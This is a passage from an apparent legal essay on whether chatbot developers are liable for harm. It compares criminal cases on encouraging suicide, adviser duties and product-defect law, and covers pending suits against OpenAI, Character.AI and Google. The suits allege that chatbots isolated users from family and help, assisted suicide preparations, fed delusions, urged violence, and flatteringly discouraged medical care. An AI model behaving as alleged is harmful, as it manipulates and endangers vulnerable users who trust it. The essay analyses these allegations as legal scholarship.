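Edelson's main precedent is the conviction of Michelle Carter. She was 17 when her boyfriend, Conrad Roy, died at 18 in July 2014. They had met two years earlier but rarely saw each other, so they talked by text message and phone, often about his depression. He had attempted suicide several times, and each time he had stopped or sought help. At first Carter urged him to get treatment, and in June 2014 she asked him to join her at a hospital where she was going for treatment. After he refused, she began helping him plan his death. She assured him that his family would cope, scolded him for delaying and made him promise to go through with it.

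On the last evening Roy began an attempt in his truck, became frightened and got out. Carter, who was on the phone with him, told him to get back in. Nobody recorded the call, so the main evidence of what she said is a text she sent to a friend two months later, saying that the death was her fault and that she could have stopped it.

A judge sitting without a jury convicted her of involuntary manslaughter, and the Supreme Judicial Court of Massachusetts affirmed the conviction in *Commonwealth v. Carter* (2019). Prosecutors had to prove that her wanton or reckless conduct caused the death, but not that she intended it. The justices thought the recklessness was obvious, since any ordinary person who knew Roy's history would have seen the danger. They found causation much harder, because Roy had done so much of the planning himself.

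The trial judge's reasoning makes the case narrower than it first appears. He found that Carter's conduct over the last two weeks was reckless but did not cause Roy's death. The judge reasoned that Roy was causing his own actions until he broke that chain of causation by getting out of the truck, as he had in earlier attempts. Carter then ordered him back in, knowing his fears in detail, and the judge concluded that her order overpowered his will. He also held against her that she called no one for help while she listened. When Carter argued on appeal that she had merely encouraged a suicide, the justices replied that she had coerced Roy.

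They also rejected her free speech defence. The law of manslaughter is aimed at conduct, they reasoned, and the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. They added that the conviction would survive even strict scrutiny, because the rule covers only pressure that overcomes a person's will to live. It does not cover a doctor, relative or friend who talks through end-of-life choices with a mature, terminally ill adult, or general discussion of suicide and euthanasia. For precedent they went back to 1816, when Massachusetts prosecuted a prisoner for murder because he had urged the man in the next cell to kill himself. (The jury acquitted him.)

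*Carter* helps the families by showing that private words sent from a distance can amount to homicide, but it does not make encouraging suicide a crime in itself. On the trial judge's findings, nearly two weeks of encouragement from a girlfriend was not enough on its own to convict her.

### Why Minnesota protected encouragement but not assistance

Five years earlier, Minnesota's highest court had considered the case of a man whose intentions were much clearer. William Melchert-Dinkel answered posts on suicide websites while posing as a suicidal young nurse. He befriended Mark Drybrough, who was 32 and lived in England, and Nadia Kajouji, a 19-year-old in Canada. He told each that he would die too and recommended a method. Both killed themselves. A Minnesota statute made it a crime to intentionally advise, encourage or assist another person's suicide, and a trial judge convicted him of advising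 and encouraging both suicides.

The Minnesota Supreme Court reversed in 2014 (*State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert–Dinkel*, reproduced by FindLaw). Suicide had not been a crime in Minnesota since 1911, and it was not a crime in Britain or Canada either, so neither the incitement exception nor the one for solicitation applied. The state also argued that the defendant's words were integral to the crime of assisting suicide, but the justices called this circular because the statute treated words alone as the crime. His lies did not count as fraud because he had gained nothing of material value from them.

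The court then applied strict scrutiny, upholding the ban on assisting suicide but striking down the bans on advising and encouraging it. The justices said that assisting means providing what someone needs to commit suicide, which can include instructions. Because the statute referred to "another" person rather than "others," they read it as covering only speech aimed at one individual. The bans on advising and encouraging failed because they would also have applied to people who offered emotional support or defended suicide in a conversation. The justices regarded support for suicide, however distasteful, as a viewpoint on a public question.

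One dissenter, Justice Page, agreed with striking down those two bans but thought that assistance should require a concrete act. He warned that the state might otherwise prosecute the publisher of a book that describes suicides. The majority answered that a book is not directed at an individual. The court thus upheld the ban on assistance partly because it concerned speech directed at one person, but it struck down the ban on encouragement even for a speaker who wrote privately to one suicidal person and wanted that person to die.

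The case then went back to the trial judge, who convicted Melchert-Dinkel of assisting Drybrough and attempting to assist Kajouji. The Minnesota Court of Appeals, in *State of Minnesota v. William Francis Melchert-Dinkel* (2015), upheld the first conviction because he had sent Drybrough detailed instructions. It reversed the second. He had answered Kajouji's practical questions and entered into a suicide pact with her, but the judges classed this as advice, encouragement and comfort. (The opinion is unpublished, which limits its value as a precedent.)

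In Minnesota, practical help led to a conviction but emotional pressure did not, while nearly the reverse happened in Massachusetts. The Massachusetts reasoning is probably easier to challenge. It treated Carter's words as integral to a crime that consisted largely of those words, which looks much like the circular reasoning the Minnesota justices had rejected. The US Supreme Court has since held, in *Chiles v. Salazar*, that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it that. The fallback argument, that a rule against coercing a vulnerable person into suicide would survive strict scrutiny, seems stronger.

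### What the families allege

Adam Raine's parents describe a relationship that developed over several months. By McHugh's account of their case, ChatGPT at first encouraged Adam to seek support but eventually stopped. When he wrote that his brother was his best friend, it replied that his brother had "only met the version of you you let him see." It added that it had seen everything and was still his friend. When Adam later wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plan where his parents might find it and stop him, ChatGPT told him not to leave it. It also allegedly assessed his preparations and offered to improve them.

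If these allegations are true, the first part of the story closely resembles *Carter*. An adviser who had recommended help stopped recommending it, became the main confidant and discouraged a rescue. The ending is less similar, because none of the messages McHugh quotes corresponds to the order to get back into the truck. The Massachusetts trial judge reasoned that everything before that order was reckless but did not cause the death. The alleged help with Adam's preparations fits Minnesota's definition of assistance much better. Edelson compares the case to *Carter*, but *Melchert-Dinkel* may support him better on this point. The Minnesota statute punishes only intentional help, however.

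The Raines are suing for damages and can rely on negligence, so the two criminal cases help them mainly in answering the First Amendment defence.

McHugh also describes a suit over the death of Christian Faith Madison, a 29-year-old mother. Her family alleges that ChatGPT fuelled her belief that she was a religious prophet, even after she told it she had been hospitalised for her mental health and was worried she was delusional. When she raised the subject of suicide, it allegedly replied, in part, "This is not suicide. This is surrender." Such a reply would be very dangerous to a woman in her condition, but it contains no instructions, so under the Minnesota ruling it would probably count as protected encouragement. That is a good reason to doubt that the court drew the line in the right place, at least for a speaker who has been told that the listener is ill.

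California's law, as written, goes further. Section 401(a) of its Penal Code makes it a felony to deliberately aid, advise or encourage another person to commit suicide. Lawyers for several families cite it and the section on involuntary manslaughter in a memorandum attached to the San Francisco Superior Court's order in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The order coordinated their suits with the Raines' and did not rule on the merits. Because section 401(a) names encouragement, it comes closer than any other law discussed here to what the families describe, but it is also close to the wording that Minnesota struck down. California's courts need not follow Minnesota, though OpenAI will presumably ask them to. The word "deliberately" also means that someone must have acted on purpose.

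### Facts from public sources

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several more at Florida State University. PBS reported that the accused, a student called Phoenix Ikner, pleaded not guilty. A year after the shooting, Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI. According to NPR's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, he said ChatGPT had advised Ikner about weapons and when the campus would be busy. Florida law treats anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime as equally responsible for it. A mass shooting is a crime, so the gap that troubled the Minnesota court does not exist here.

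OpenAI spokesperson Kate Waters told NPR that ChatGPT had given factual answers, that the information was widely available from public sources on the internet, and that the chatbot "did not encourage or promote illegal or harmful activity." Even if she is right about encouragement, that doesn't answer the accusation of aiding, because a person can aid a crime without encouraging it.

A person can be convicted for giving such help even when the information is publicly available. Melchert-Dinkel pointed out that Drybrough had asked about methods before hearing from him and had also received instructions from someone else. The Minnesota Court of Appeals still upheld the conviction, because Melchert-Dinkel's help did not have to be the only cause of the death.

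The reply is much stronger if ChatGPT had no reason to suspect what Ikner was planning. A librarian who tells a student when the union is busiest has probably helped him meet his friends. But if he has just told her that he wants to shoot people there, the same answer helps him plan the shooting, even if the busy hours are posted on the door. So the case should depend heavily on what Ikner had already typed. The more than 200 AI messages in evidence in his criminal case may show this.

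Vandana Joshi, whose husband, Tiru Chabba, was one of the two people killed, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. She alleges that ChatGPT "inflamed and encouraged" Ikner's delusions as well as supplying facts (The Washington Times, 2026). PBS reported that she also argues OpenAI should have built in a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate. This argument resembles the finding that Carter should have called for help, although Carter was listening to a suicide attempt in progress.

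Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI denied wrongdoing when Joshi sued. The company later asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company from the suit, as Law360 reported in *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Winning that point would not be enough, because a negligence claim also requires a duty. As of early December 2026, no ruling on the motion had been reported.

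A survivor of the FSU shooting filed another federal suit against OpenAI in August, claiming that ChatGPT helped plan the attack (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*). Florida had brought its own civil suit in June, accusing OpenAI of aiding and abetting mass shooters (NPR, *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*). In September a federal judge sent Florida's suit back to state court without deciding whether OpenAI was liable (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Attorney General Uthmeier then sought to stop OpenAI's development work in a further filing (Rohrer, 2026, *AG Uthmeier seeks to prevent OpenAI development with new filing*).

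The criminal investigation shows the limits of the "if ChatGPT were a person" comparison for a prosecutor. Uthmeier's office subpoenaed OpenAI's policies on user threats, its organisational charts and a list of the employees who work on ChatGPT, presumably to find out which people knew what. He told reporters that his office would look at "who knew what, designed what, or should have done what." Knowledge could support a charge of aiding a crime, but "should have done" is closer to the language of negligence. He also admitted that he wasn't certain OpenAI had any criminal liability. In September he proposed a law with criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots engage in crimes (Espy, 2026, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). He would have less need for a new law if he were confident that existing law covered the shooting.

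### Who raised the subject, and who pushed

Roy researched suicide on his own, Drybrough asked strangers about it, and Madison's family accepts that she brought it up with ChatGPT. Carter and Melchert-Dinkel were convicted even though the listener had raised the subject first. But causation is harder to prove when the listener raises it first, because the person might have gone ahead without encouragement. That objection is much weaker if the speaker introduced the idea.

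A father's lawsuit against Google, filed after his son's suicide, may be a case of that kind. It concerns "missions" that Gemini allegedly set the son. According to NPR, the father alleges in court documents that Gemini pushed his son to "stage a mass casualty attack" near Miami International Airport and to hurt strangers. If the father can prove this, Gemini urged a specific crime, which goes well beyond supplying facts or agreeing with its user. Solicitation would therefore fit the alleged missions much better than it fits the suicide, though a prosecutor would still have to prove intent.

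Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage violence or self-harm, that its models are not perfect, and that Gemini had referred the man to a crisis hotline many times. Those referrals are evidence that Google took precautions, which would help it against a negligence claim. They are a weaker answer to the claim that a person would be liable for the same words, because Carter had also told Roy to get treatment before she started pressing him to die.

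Many of the worrying conversations are probably less extreme ones in which a user proposes something and the model agrees. The older cases offer little guidance on agreement, perhaps because few people will agree with a friend for hours every night. Edelson's description of gradually intensifying validation suggests that constant agreement can influence someone as effectively as an order. Evidence would have to show whether it does, and a court that asks only whether the chatbot gave a command could miss that influence.

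The chatbot is agreeing with the man when it tells him that his landlord deserves it, but it is urging him to commit a crime when it tells him to go ahead and burn the van. Even then, the problem of intent remains. Adam Kunz, a former lawyer who studies cults and coercion, told McHugh that coercion in law requires intent, which AI can't have, at least for now. Carter's conviction shows that recklessness is sometimes enough, but she knew the person she was writing to, unlike anyone at the developer.

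## The view that the duty comes from acting as an adviser

Supporters of a third view argue that if a chatbot acts as a user's adviser, the developer should be responsible for its careless advice, even if no harm was intended. On this view, someone who learns a person's situation, invites that person's reliance and recommends a course of action takes on duties that a publisher doesn't have. If Maria's accountant means well but carelessly tells her that she can skip Friday's tax payment, she can sue over the penalties, but she could not sue the author of the book on unjust taxes for the same mistake.

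### One adviser, a newsletter and a telephone line

The clearest illustration is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe ran a registered investment advisory company. In 1981 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) revoked the registration and barred him from working with any investment adviser, because he had been convicted of misappropriating a client's money and of tampering with evidence to cover up fraud. He kept publishing newsletters that recommended particular stocks. The main one had between 3,000 and 19,000 subscribers, who could also call a hotline for current information. The SEC sued to stop him.

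The trial judge let Lowe keep publishing his newsletters but forbade him to advise subscribers by telephone, by individual letter or in person. An appeals court then ruled against the newsletters too, but the Supreme Court reversed that ruling. By then Lowe was no longer contesting the ban on the hotline, so he could recommend stocks in a newsletter with 19,000 readers but could not discuss them with individual subscribers by telephone.

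The majority relied on the wording of the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, which exempts genuine publications of general and regular circulation, and did not decide the First Amendment question. Justice Stevens read the Act as covering people who give "personalized advice attuned to a client's concerns," whether in speech or in writing. Advice about a specific stock is personal only if it is tailored to someone's portfolio or needs. He thought fraud and overreaching were much greater dangers in personal dealings than in newsletters sold to the public.

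An adviser under the Act must register and must not defraud clients. In an earlier case, the Court allowed the SEC to make an adviser disclose that he bought stocks shortly before recommending them and sold them once the price rose. The Act applies only to investment advice given for compensation, so it would not cover most chatbot conversations.

Justice White, writing for himself and two others, offered a test that would apply more widely. He wrote that a person practises a profession by taking a client's affairs "personally in hand" and purporting to exercise judgment for the client in light of the client's circumstances. The government may license people who do that, but a licensing rule restricts speech and must satisfy the First Amendment where that personal connection is missing. This is probably the best short statement of what makes someone an adviser, though *Chiles v. Salazar*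 has since made it harder to treat a professional's words as merely part of the practice. A chatbot that answers questions about Maria's own debts is much closer to the hotline than to the newsletter.

### When a stranger owes a duty of care

Outside finance, the question usually arises in negligence suits. People generally have no duty to protect strangers from harm they did not create. A special relationship, such as that between doctor and patient, creates a duty because one side depends on the other, and that duty can extend to people outside the relationship. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. That rule would help the landlord whose van is at risk only if a court treated the chatbot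 as something like a therapist.

Jane Bambauer, a law professor who says "buyer beware" is the usual rule for generally available speech, examined these duties in a 2023 essay. Its introduction, which appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Journal of Free Speech Law*, notes that without a duty, a claim fails early even if the plaintiff could prove carelessness, causation and damages. According to the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications' *Negligent AI Speech*, she expects courts to ask what kind of relationship the user and the AI have. If a court saw them as strangers, it would treat the output much like a book, because strangers have little reason to trust each other about health. A specialised medical or financial system could owe the same duty as a professional. She suggests that courts start by presuming that AI output is like search results or mass media.

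In another analogy, which Margot Kaminski describes in her Jotwell review of the essay, Bambauer compares a model to a precocious child who wanders off. Parents can be liable for negligent supervision, so a court that applied the analogy would ask what the developer had done to find and reduce recurring harms. Bambauer calls the analogy "useful, if strained."

Volokh and Bambauer (2025) discussed the problem on their podcast after the mother of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, sued Character.AI over his suicide. He had spent hours talking to a chatbot modelled on a character from *Game of Thrones*. Bambauer saw no special relationship and was glad that courts had refused to treat technology companies as fiduciaries, who must put their users' interests first. But she pointed out that ordinary negligence sometimes covers careless words, such as a false assurance that no car is coming.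 She wondered whether someone who watched an obsessed teenager deteriorate might breach that ordinary duty by asking about suicide. She added that companies that keep records of each user's words may be able to predict who is likely to come to harm.

Volokh replied that a chatbot is still a program meant for many people, and that its developer can't tell whether a user is suicidal or playing along. That is a fair point about an ambiguous line in a role-play, but it is much less convincing when a user has described his symptoms and asked whether to go to hospital.

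### Loyalty, competence and unfair persuasion

Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, accepts the comparison with fiduciaries that Bambauer rejects. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), he argued that some online companies resemble doctors and lawyers because they collect sensitive information, present themselves as trustworthy and know far more about their users than their users know about them. He would give such companies duties of care, confidentiality and loyalty, though narrower than a doctor's. A company would have to avoid winning someone's trust and then using the person's disclosures against them, for instance by timing a sales pitch for when a user has just admitted to being lonely, but it would not have to look after the user's general welfare. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that the directors of these companies already owe loyalty to shareholders,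 who may profit from such pitches.

Claudia Haupt is more concerned with competence. In *Professional Speech* (2016), she describes a profession as a community with shared knowledge and methods, whose members clients consult because they lack that knowledge. A professional advising a client must stay within the range of advice that the profession regards as defensible. A doctor may choose between two respected treatments but can't invent a third and claim free speech as a defense when it fails. M. Gregg Bloche, who teaches health law at Georgetown, warns in Bloomberg Government's *Conversion Therapy Ruling Radically Upends Professional Standards* (2026) that *Chiles* has put the enforcement of such standards in doubt. A chatbot belongs to no profession, but a court could compare its medical advice with what competent doctors say.

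The contract doctrine of undue influence applies even where no expertise is involved. It lets people cancel an agreement they made under unfair persuasion by someone who dominated them or whom they could justifiably trust to look after their welfare. In the California case *Odorizzi v. Bloomfield School District* (1966), police arrested a teacher, who by his account then went about 40 hours without sleep. His principal and the district superintendent came to his apartment, said they had his interests at heart, told him there was no time to see a lawyer, and got him to resign. The appeals court let him try to cancel the resignation. It listed warning signs such as an unusual time and place, a demand to finish at once, and the lack of an independent adviser.

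A late-night conversation with a chatbot could show several of those signs. But a finding of undue influence normally only undoes the transaction, so it would help a user who had bought something but do little for one who ended up in hospital after following bad advice.

### A general chatbot, a companion and a sales assistant

These accounts overlap enough to give a workable set of conditions, and different services meet them to different degrees.

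| Condition | General chatbot | Companion app | Operator's sales assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the person's situation | Often, once the user explains a problem or uploads records | Usually, after weeks of conversation | Partly: needs, budget and past orders |
| Invites reliance | Depends on the marketing and on what the model offers to do | Yes for comfort, less clearly for expert advice | Yes, about the operator's own products and rules |
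| Recommends a course | Usually when the user asks | Sometimes, in the character's voice | Yes, normally a purchase |
| User depends on it | Depends on the subject and the user's alternatives | Some users do, emotionally | Little when comparing products, more for the operator's terms |
| Conflict of interest | The developer may gain from longer use | The developer gains from attachment | The operator gains from the sale |

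A general chatbot meets the conditions in some conversations and not in others. Telling a user the capital of Peru does not make it an adviser, but it becomes something very like one when a user uploads blood tests, answers follow-up questions and receives a treatment plan, even though the change happens gradually and nobody agrees to it.

Companion apps offer comfort more than expertise, so a duty of loyalty suits them better than a professional standard of competence. Character.AI's maker has argued that Setzer's mother did not allege any recognised legal duty, according to slides in George Mason University's *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026). Ordinary negligence law gives users in such cases limited protection against purely emotional or financial injury. Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* proposes widening the duty of care to cover those injuries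 when a model's behaviour closely resembles serious wrongdoing by a human.

A customer knows that a sales assistant wants to sell something, so the operator probably owes the customer little loyalty, but it still has to be accurate about its own terms. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a tribunal in British Columbia held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation after its chatbot misinformed a passenger about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. English law could lead to a similar result because, according to the barristers' magazine *Counsel*, an adviser under contract owes a parallel duty of care in tort. If the assistant offers to find whatever is best for the customer, the operator invites a different kind of trust and should at least disclose that it recommends only its own products.

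### A pastor's lawsuit over medical advice

Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor who lives in Florida, sued OpenAI in San Francisco in July 2026. His account, in Tech Justice Law's *Winters v. OpenAI* (2026), is still unproven.

Winters had spent years seeing doctors who, he says, largely dismissed his pain. He began using ChatGPT in June 2024 for questions about geography, politics and the Bible. That October he asked why his thigh went numb, and ChatGPT told him to consult a healthcare provider. When he asked about a prostate test in February 2025, it asked whether the results were his and offered to help him develop a treatment plan. He also uploaded X-rays and laboratory results. ChatGPT saved memories about him, including that he believed in trusting God more than himself. He says the disclaimers became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

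In June 2025 dizziness forced him to stop in the middle of a sermon. Emergency workers judged him stable. ChatGPT allegedly diagnosed dysautonomia, a disorder of the nerves that regulate functions such as blood pressure, and wrote him a recovery plan. It told him he was already doing "90% of what a dysautonomia-aware clinic would recommend." He spent the following weeks mostly in a recliner. When he wrote that people at his church thought he was crazy for not going to hospital, it called his choice "incredibly brave." On July 13 he nearly died from blood clots in both lungs, which his doctors blamed on the immobility. When his wife, a registered nurse, wanted him to enter a rehabilitation programme afterwards, ChatGPT allegedly warned him that her opinion "may not be safe for your unique situation."

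If Winters can prove this, ChatGPT had information about his circumstances, encouraged him to rely on it and recommended a course of action. It also discouraged him from listening to other advisers, which was one of the court's concerns in *Odorizzi*. Causation is less certain. His doctors thought smaller clots might have caused some of the earlier symptoms, in which case he was already ill when the advice to rest began. But a careful adviser would have sent him to a doctor because he might already be ill.

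His lawyers don't claim malpractice or breach of fiduciary duty, perhaps because they would have to prove a professional relationship. Most of their eight claims treat ChatGPT as a defective product or allege unfair business practices, and the negligence claims rest on a duty to all foreseeable users. The claim closest to the adviser view relies on California's ban on practising medicine without a certificate. They also cite a California law on AI and health licences, but it took effect in January 2026, months after the embolism. In public, his lawyer Matthew Bergman directly compares ChatGPT to a medical adviser, saying it "acted like a medical authority while having none of the responsibility," according to the Social Media Victims Law Center's *Pastor Sues After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care*.

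### No licence, no agreement and a disclaimer

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and that nobody should substitute it for medical care, according to MDLinx's *Pastor says ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed him*. The lack of a licence is a weak defence on its own, because someone who sets up as a doctor without one owes patients no less care than a real doctor does. A stronger version of OpenAI's point is that ChatGPT never claimed to be a doctor, so Winters had no good reason to treat it as one. Whether that is right depends on the conversations, since someone who reads your test results, names your illness and sets your doses is inviting you to rely on them even if they don't call themselves a doctor.

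Winters's lawyers say that the only disclaimer told users ChatGPT could make mistakes and that they should check important information. A warning can prevent reliance if it arrives with the advice, as the reply about his thigh apparently did. A permanent disclaimer does much less when the reply beside it suggests that a clinic visit would add little. Developers can also foresee that many people will ignore the disclaimer. Hansen's *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* cites a Mesothelioma Center study in which 52% of Americans had used AI to check symptoms. A third of those users said they would skip or delay care if the AI told them they didn't need it.

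The hardest objection to answer is that nobody at OpenAI agreed to advise Winters. A doctor can decline a patient, but a chatbot responds to anyone who uses it, and its developer doesn't know which users have started to depend on it. Supporters can reply that the developer decides in advance whether its model will ask follow-up questions, remember the answers and offer treatment plans, and so chooses to enter a certain kind of relationship with whoever uses it. This argument stretches the idea of a relationship quite far, and a court that follows Bambauer's presumption will probably not accept it for a general-purpose model.

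### What a duty could do to cheap advice

Many people ask a chatbot because they can't afford a professional or, like Winters, because professionals have not helped. If detailed advice creates a duty and vague advice does not, developers have a reason to make their models vague. Legislators could do more damage by forbidding the advice altogether. Barthold (2026) argues in *Why the First Amendment Protects AI* that sweeping bans on expert advice from AI would fail strict scrutiny. He may well be right about bans, but a negligence suit leaves the developer free to offer good advice.

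Vague answers may also expose developers to liability. Gringras says in *Defensive AI* that most leading models hedge when a layperson describes symptoms but give a physician the full clinical picture. He argues that a developer could be liable if its model identifies a life-threatening condition and withholds the finding. A sensible duty would therefore have to penalise withholding information when that is dangerous, as well as giving dangerously confident answers.

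These suits allege clear failures rather than subtle trade-offs. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that in another suit, the family of Samuel Nelson, a college student who died of an overdose, claims that ChatGPT "actively recommended" mixing Xanax and kratom. Users would lose nothing of value if models stopped giving that advice. The crude restrictions that Tone predicts are a bigger risk in closer cases.

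### Why welcome advice can carry the heavier duty

On this view the duty depends on reliance, so it can be stricter for advice that people want than for persuasion they resist. Suppose Maria asks a chatbot how to handle her tax debt, tells it what she earns and follows its plan. The developer might then owe her competence and perhaps loyalty. Suppose instead that an advocacy group's chatbot messages her unprompted and argues that she should stop paying taxes. She knows it is partisan and tells it nothing. The group is trying much harder to change her mind, but it owes her no adviser's duty. In harassment law, by contrast, the listener's unwillingness justifies the restriction.

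Tying the duty to the adviser's role makes some sense because people are on guard with a car salesman but less so with a doctor, so a careless or disloyal doctor can do more harm with less effort. But this view doesn't cover persuasion that works on people who believe they are resisting it, and it gives a persuader a reason to act as an adviser first. A companion app might give a lonely user kind and sensible advice for a month and then suggest an expensive upgrade. By then the user has no reason to take the suggestion as a sales pitch, which is why courts deciding undue influence claims consider both the request and the trust that came before it.

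## The view that the chatbot is a designed product

In most of the claims in Scott Winters's suit, his lawyers argue that OpenAI built ChatGPT badly and released it anyway. These claims do not depend on whether ChatGPT was acting as his adviser. On this fourth view, the developer's duty applies to decisions it made before any user logged in, such as how readily the model agrees, whether it remembers people, and what it does when someone mentions suicide. A court that accepts this view has to decide whether the company could reasonably have built the product differently, and whether doing so would have prevented an injury. It does not have to decide whether a reply is more like a pamphlet or a private conversation.

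If the man burned the van, the landlord's lawyer would mainly ask why the model agrees with angry people late at night, whether the developer had tested for that, and whether a version that pushed back would have been just as useful. She would spend little time on what "go ahead" meant.

### Defects and warnings

Suppose a company sells a space heater that keeps running after it tips over, and a curtain catches fire. Every heater was built as the company planned, so lawyers would call the fault a design defect. A wiring mistake in that one heater would instead be a manufacturing defect. The usual way to prove a design defect is to describe a reasonable alternative design, meaning a version that would have prevented the fire at an acceptable cost and still worked as a heater. Adding a cheap switch that cuts the power when the heater tips over would qualify.

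Failure to warn is a separate claim. The buyer argues that the company knew or should have known of a danger that ordinary buyers wouldn't recognise, and didn't tell them about it.

States differ on the details. In California, where many of the ChatGPT suits are, plaintiffs can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused the injury. In the second case, the maker must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. Liability for defective products is often strict, so plaintiffs need not prove carelessness, although most also allege negligence. That is why companies resist the "product" label. The slides from George Mason University note that some people call this body of law "highly punitive." In court filings, OpenAI describes ChatGPT as a "software-based service," according to the National Law Review's *California Superior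 Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

### What Judge Conway decided in *Garcia*

The leading decision is the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2025) in Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. Garcia sued Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), the company's two founders, and Google. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence had come in, so Conway had to assume that Garcia's allegations were true.

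According to Garcia, the company made its characters seem human. They stuttered, wrote "Uhm," displayed the dots that appear when a person is typing, and often insisted that they were real people. Some presented themselves as licensed therapists. The app had a 12-and-over age rating until August 2024, but it didn't check ages, and users couldn't filter out indecent content. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023, when he was 14, and within months he had written in a journal that he couldn't go a day without one of the characters. It asked him to stay faithful and not to entertain the interest of other women. His therapist, who didn't know about the app, blamed social media. In his last messages, in February 2024, he promised to come home to the character and asked what would happen if he did so right away. It answered, "please do my sweet king," and he killed himself moments later.

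That answer would be of very little use to a prosecutor because it doesn't mention death and has an innocent meaning inside the role-play. Garcia's lawyers could make the easier case that the company let a 14-year-old carry on a romance for months with software that told users it was a real person.

Conway considered the free speech defence first. She let Character Technologies rely on its users' right to receive information, comparing it to a beer seller who had gone to court over the rights of young male customers. But she declined to say that the users were receiving speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games and to people on social media. Conway replied that the company had to explain how they were alike, and in particular what made its characters' output expressive.

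Conway looked for guidance in Justice Barrett's concurrence in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media platforms moderate posts. Barrett wrote that when a platform builds an algorithm to remove posts supporting some position, the algorithm carries out the platform's own choice to exclude a message. She then imagined owners who tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let a large language model decide which posts those are. She left open whether any human being with First Amendment rights would have made an expressive choice in that situation. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like this second example, and wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that it was speech at that stage.

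This relies heavily on a question from an opinion that no other justice joined and that concerned deleting posts rather than writing replies. The question is also about the speaker, although Conway had just accepted that the listeners' rights were at issue. Corliss Lamont won his case without anyone asking whether the editors of *Peking Review* had rights under the US Constitution. Critics objected quickly. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argues that Conway was wrong to doubt that the output is speech, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls her First Amendment analysis "cursory."

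Garcia had argued that words without human intent behind them are not speech. Her lawyers cited a 1983 decision about Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners had challenged a business licence fee in Augusta, Georgia. The judges in that case had remarked that Blackie was not a person and so had no rights. According to *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case* (Bomboy, 2025), the company replied that a humorous footnote about a cat did not address the rights of listeners. The company's argument was the stronger one. Conway cited the case only for the narrower point that a chatbot has no rights of its own.

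Conway's ruling on product liability is more useful to other plaintiffs. She accepted that courts generally do not treat ideas or words as products, but held that Character.AI was a product for claims that arose from defects in the app. She based this distinction partly on a Florida case about a Lyft driver allegedly distracted by the company's app. The alleged defects included the missing age check, the lack of a way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and the characters' human mannerisms. Garcia had also complained about what the characters said, but Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects."

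Conway also found a duty of care without having to treat the chatbot as an adviser. Garcia could cite no authority for a duty based on the company's control over its app, since the company never had custody of Sewell. But Florida law imposes a duty on anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk that they are in a position to control, and Conway thought releasing Character.AI had created such a risk. If other courts agree, it will matter much less whether a chatbot is more like a doctor or a stranger.

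The claims for failure to warn and deceptive practices survived too, as did the claims against Google, which had allegedly contributed underlying technology and computing power. A company that supplies a model for someone else's app may therefore be sued along with the app's owner. Conway rejected only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, partly because the conduct had not been aimed at Garcia herself.

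Conway refused to let the defendants appeal early, and the parties settled in January 2026, so no jury heard the evidence and no appeals court reviewed her reasoning. The order does not bind other judges. The law professor Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, had already suggested that early wins like this one might give plaintiffs false hope. *Chiles v. Salazar*, decided less than three months after the settlement, has probably weakened Conway's ruling on speech, since the justices refused to treat a counselor's words as anything other than speech. Her product ruling is more likely to hold up because it can apply even if the chatbot's output is speech.

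### The suits against OpenAI

Most of the private suits against OpenAI are now in one proceeding in San Francisco, the *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (JCCP 5431). Judge Stephen Murphy ordered the coordination on 30 January 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) counted 12. The families keep their separate claims, but one judge handles the evidence and legal questions they share. The motion for coordination described eight of the cases. Five of those concern the deaths of people aged 16 to 48, the youngest of whom was Adam Raine.

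In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved the plaintiffs' team of lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026), which lists Microsoft as a defendant alongside OpenAI. The litigation is still at an early stage, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

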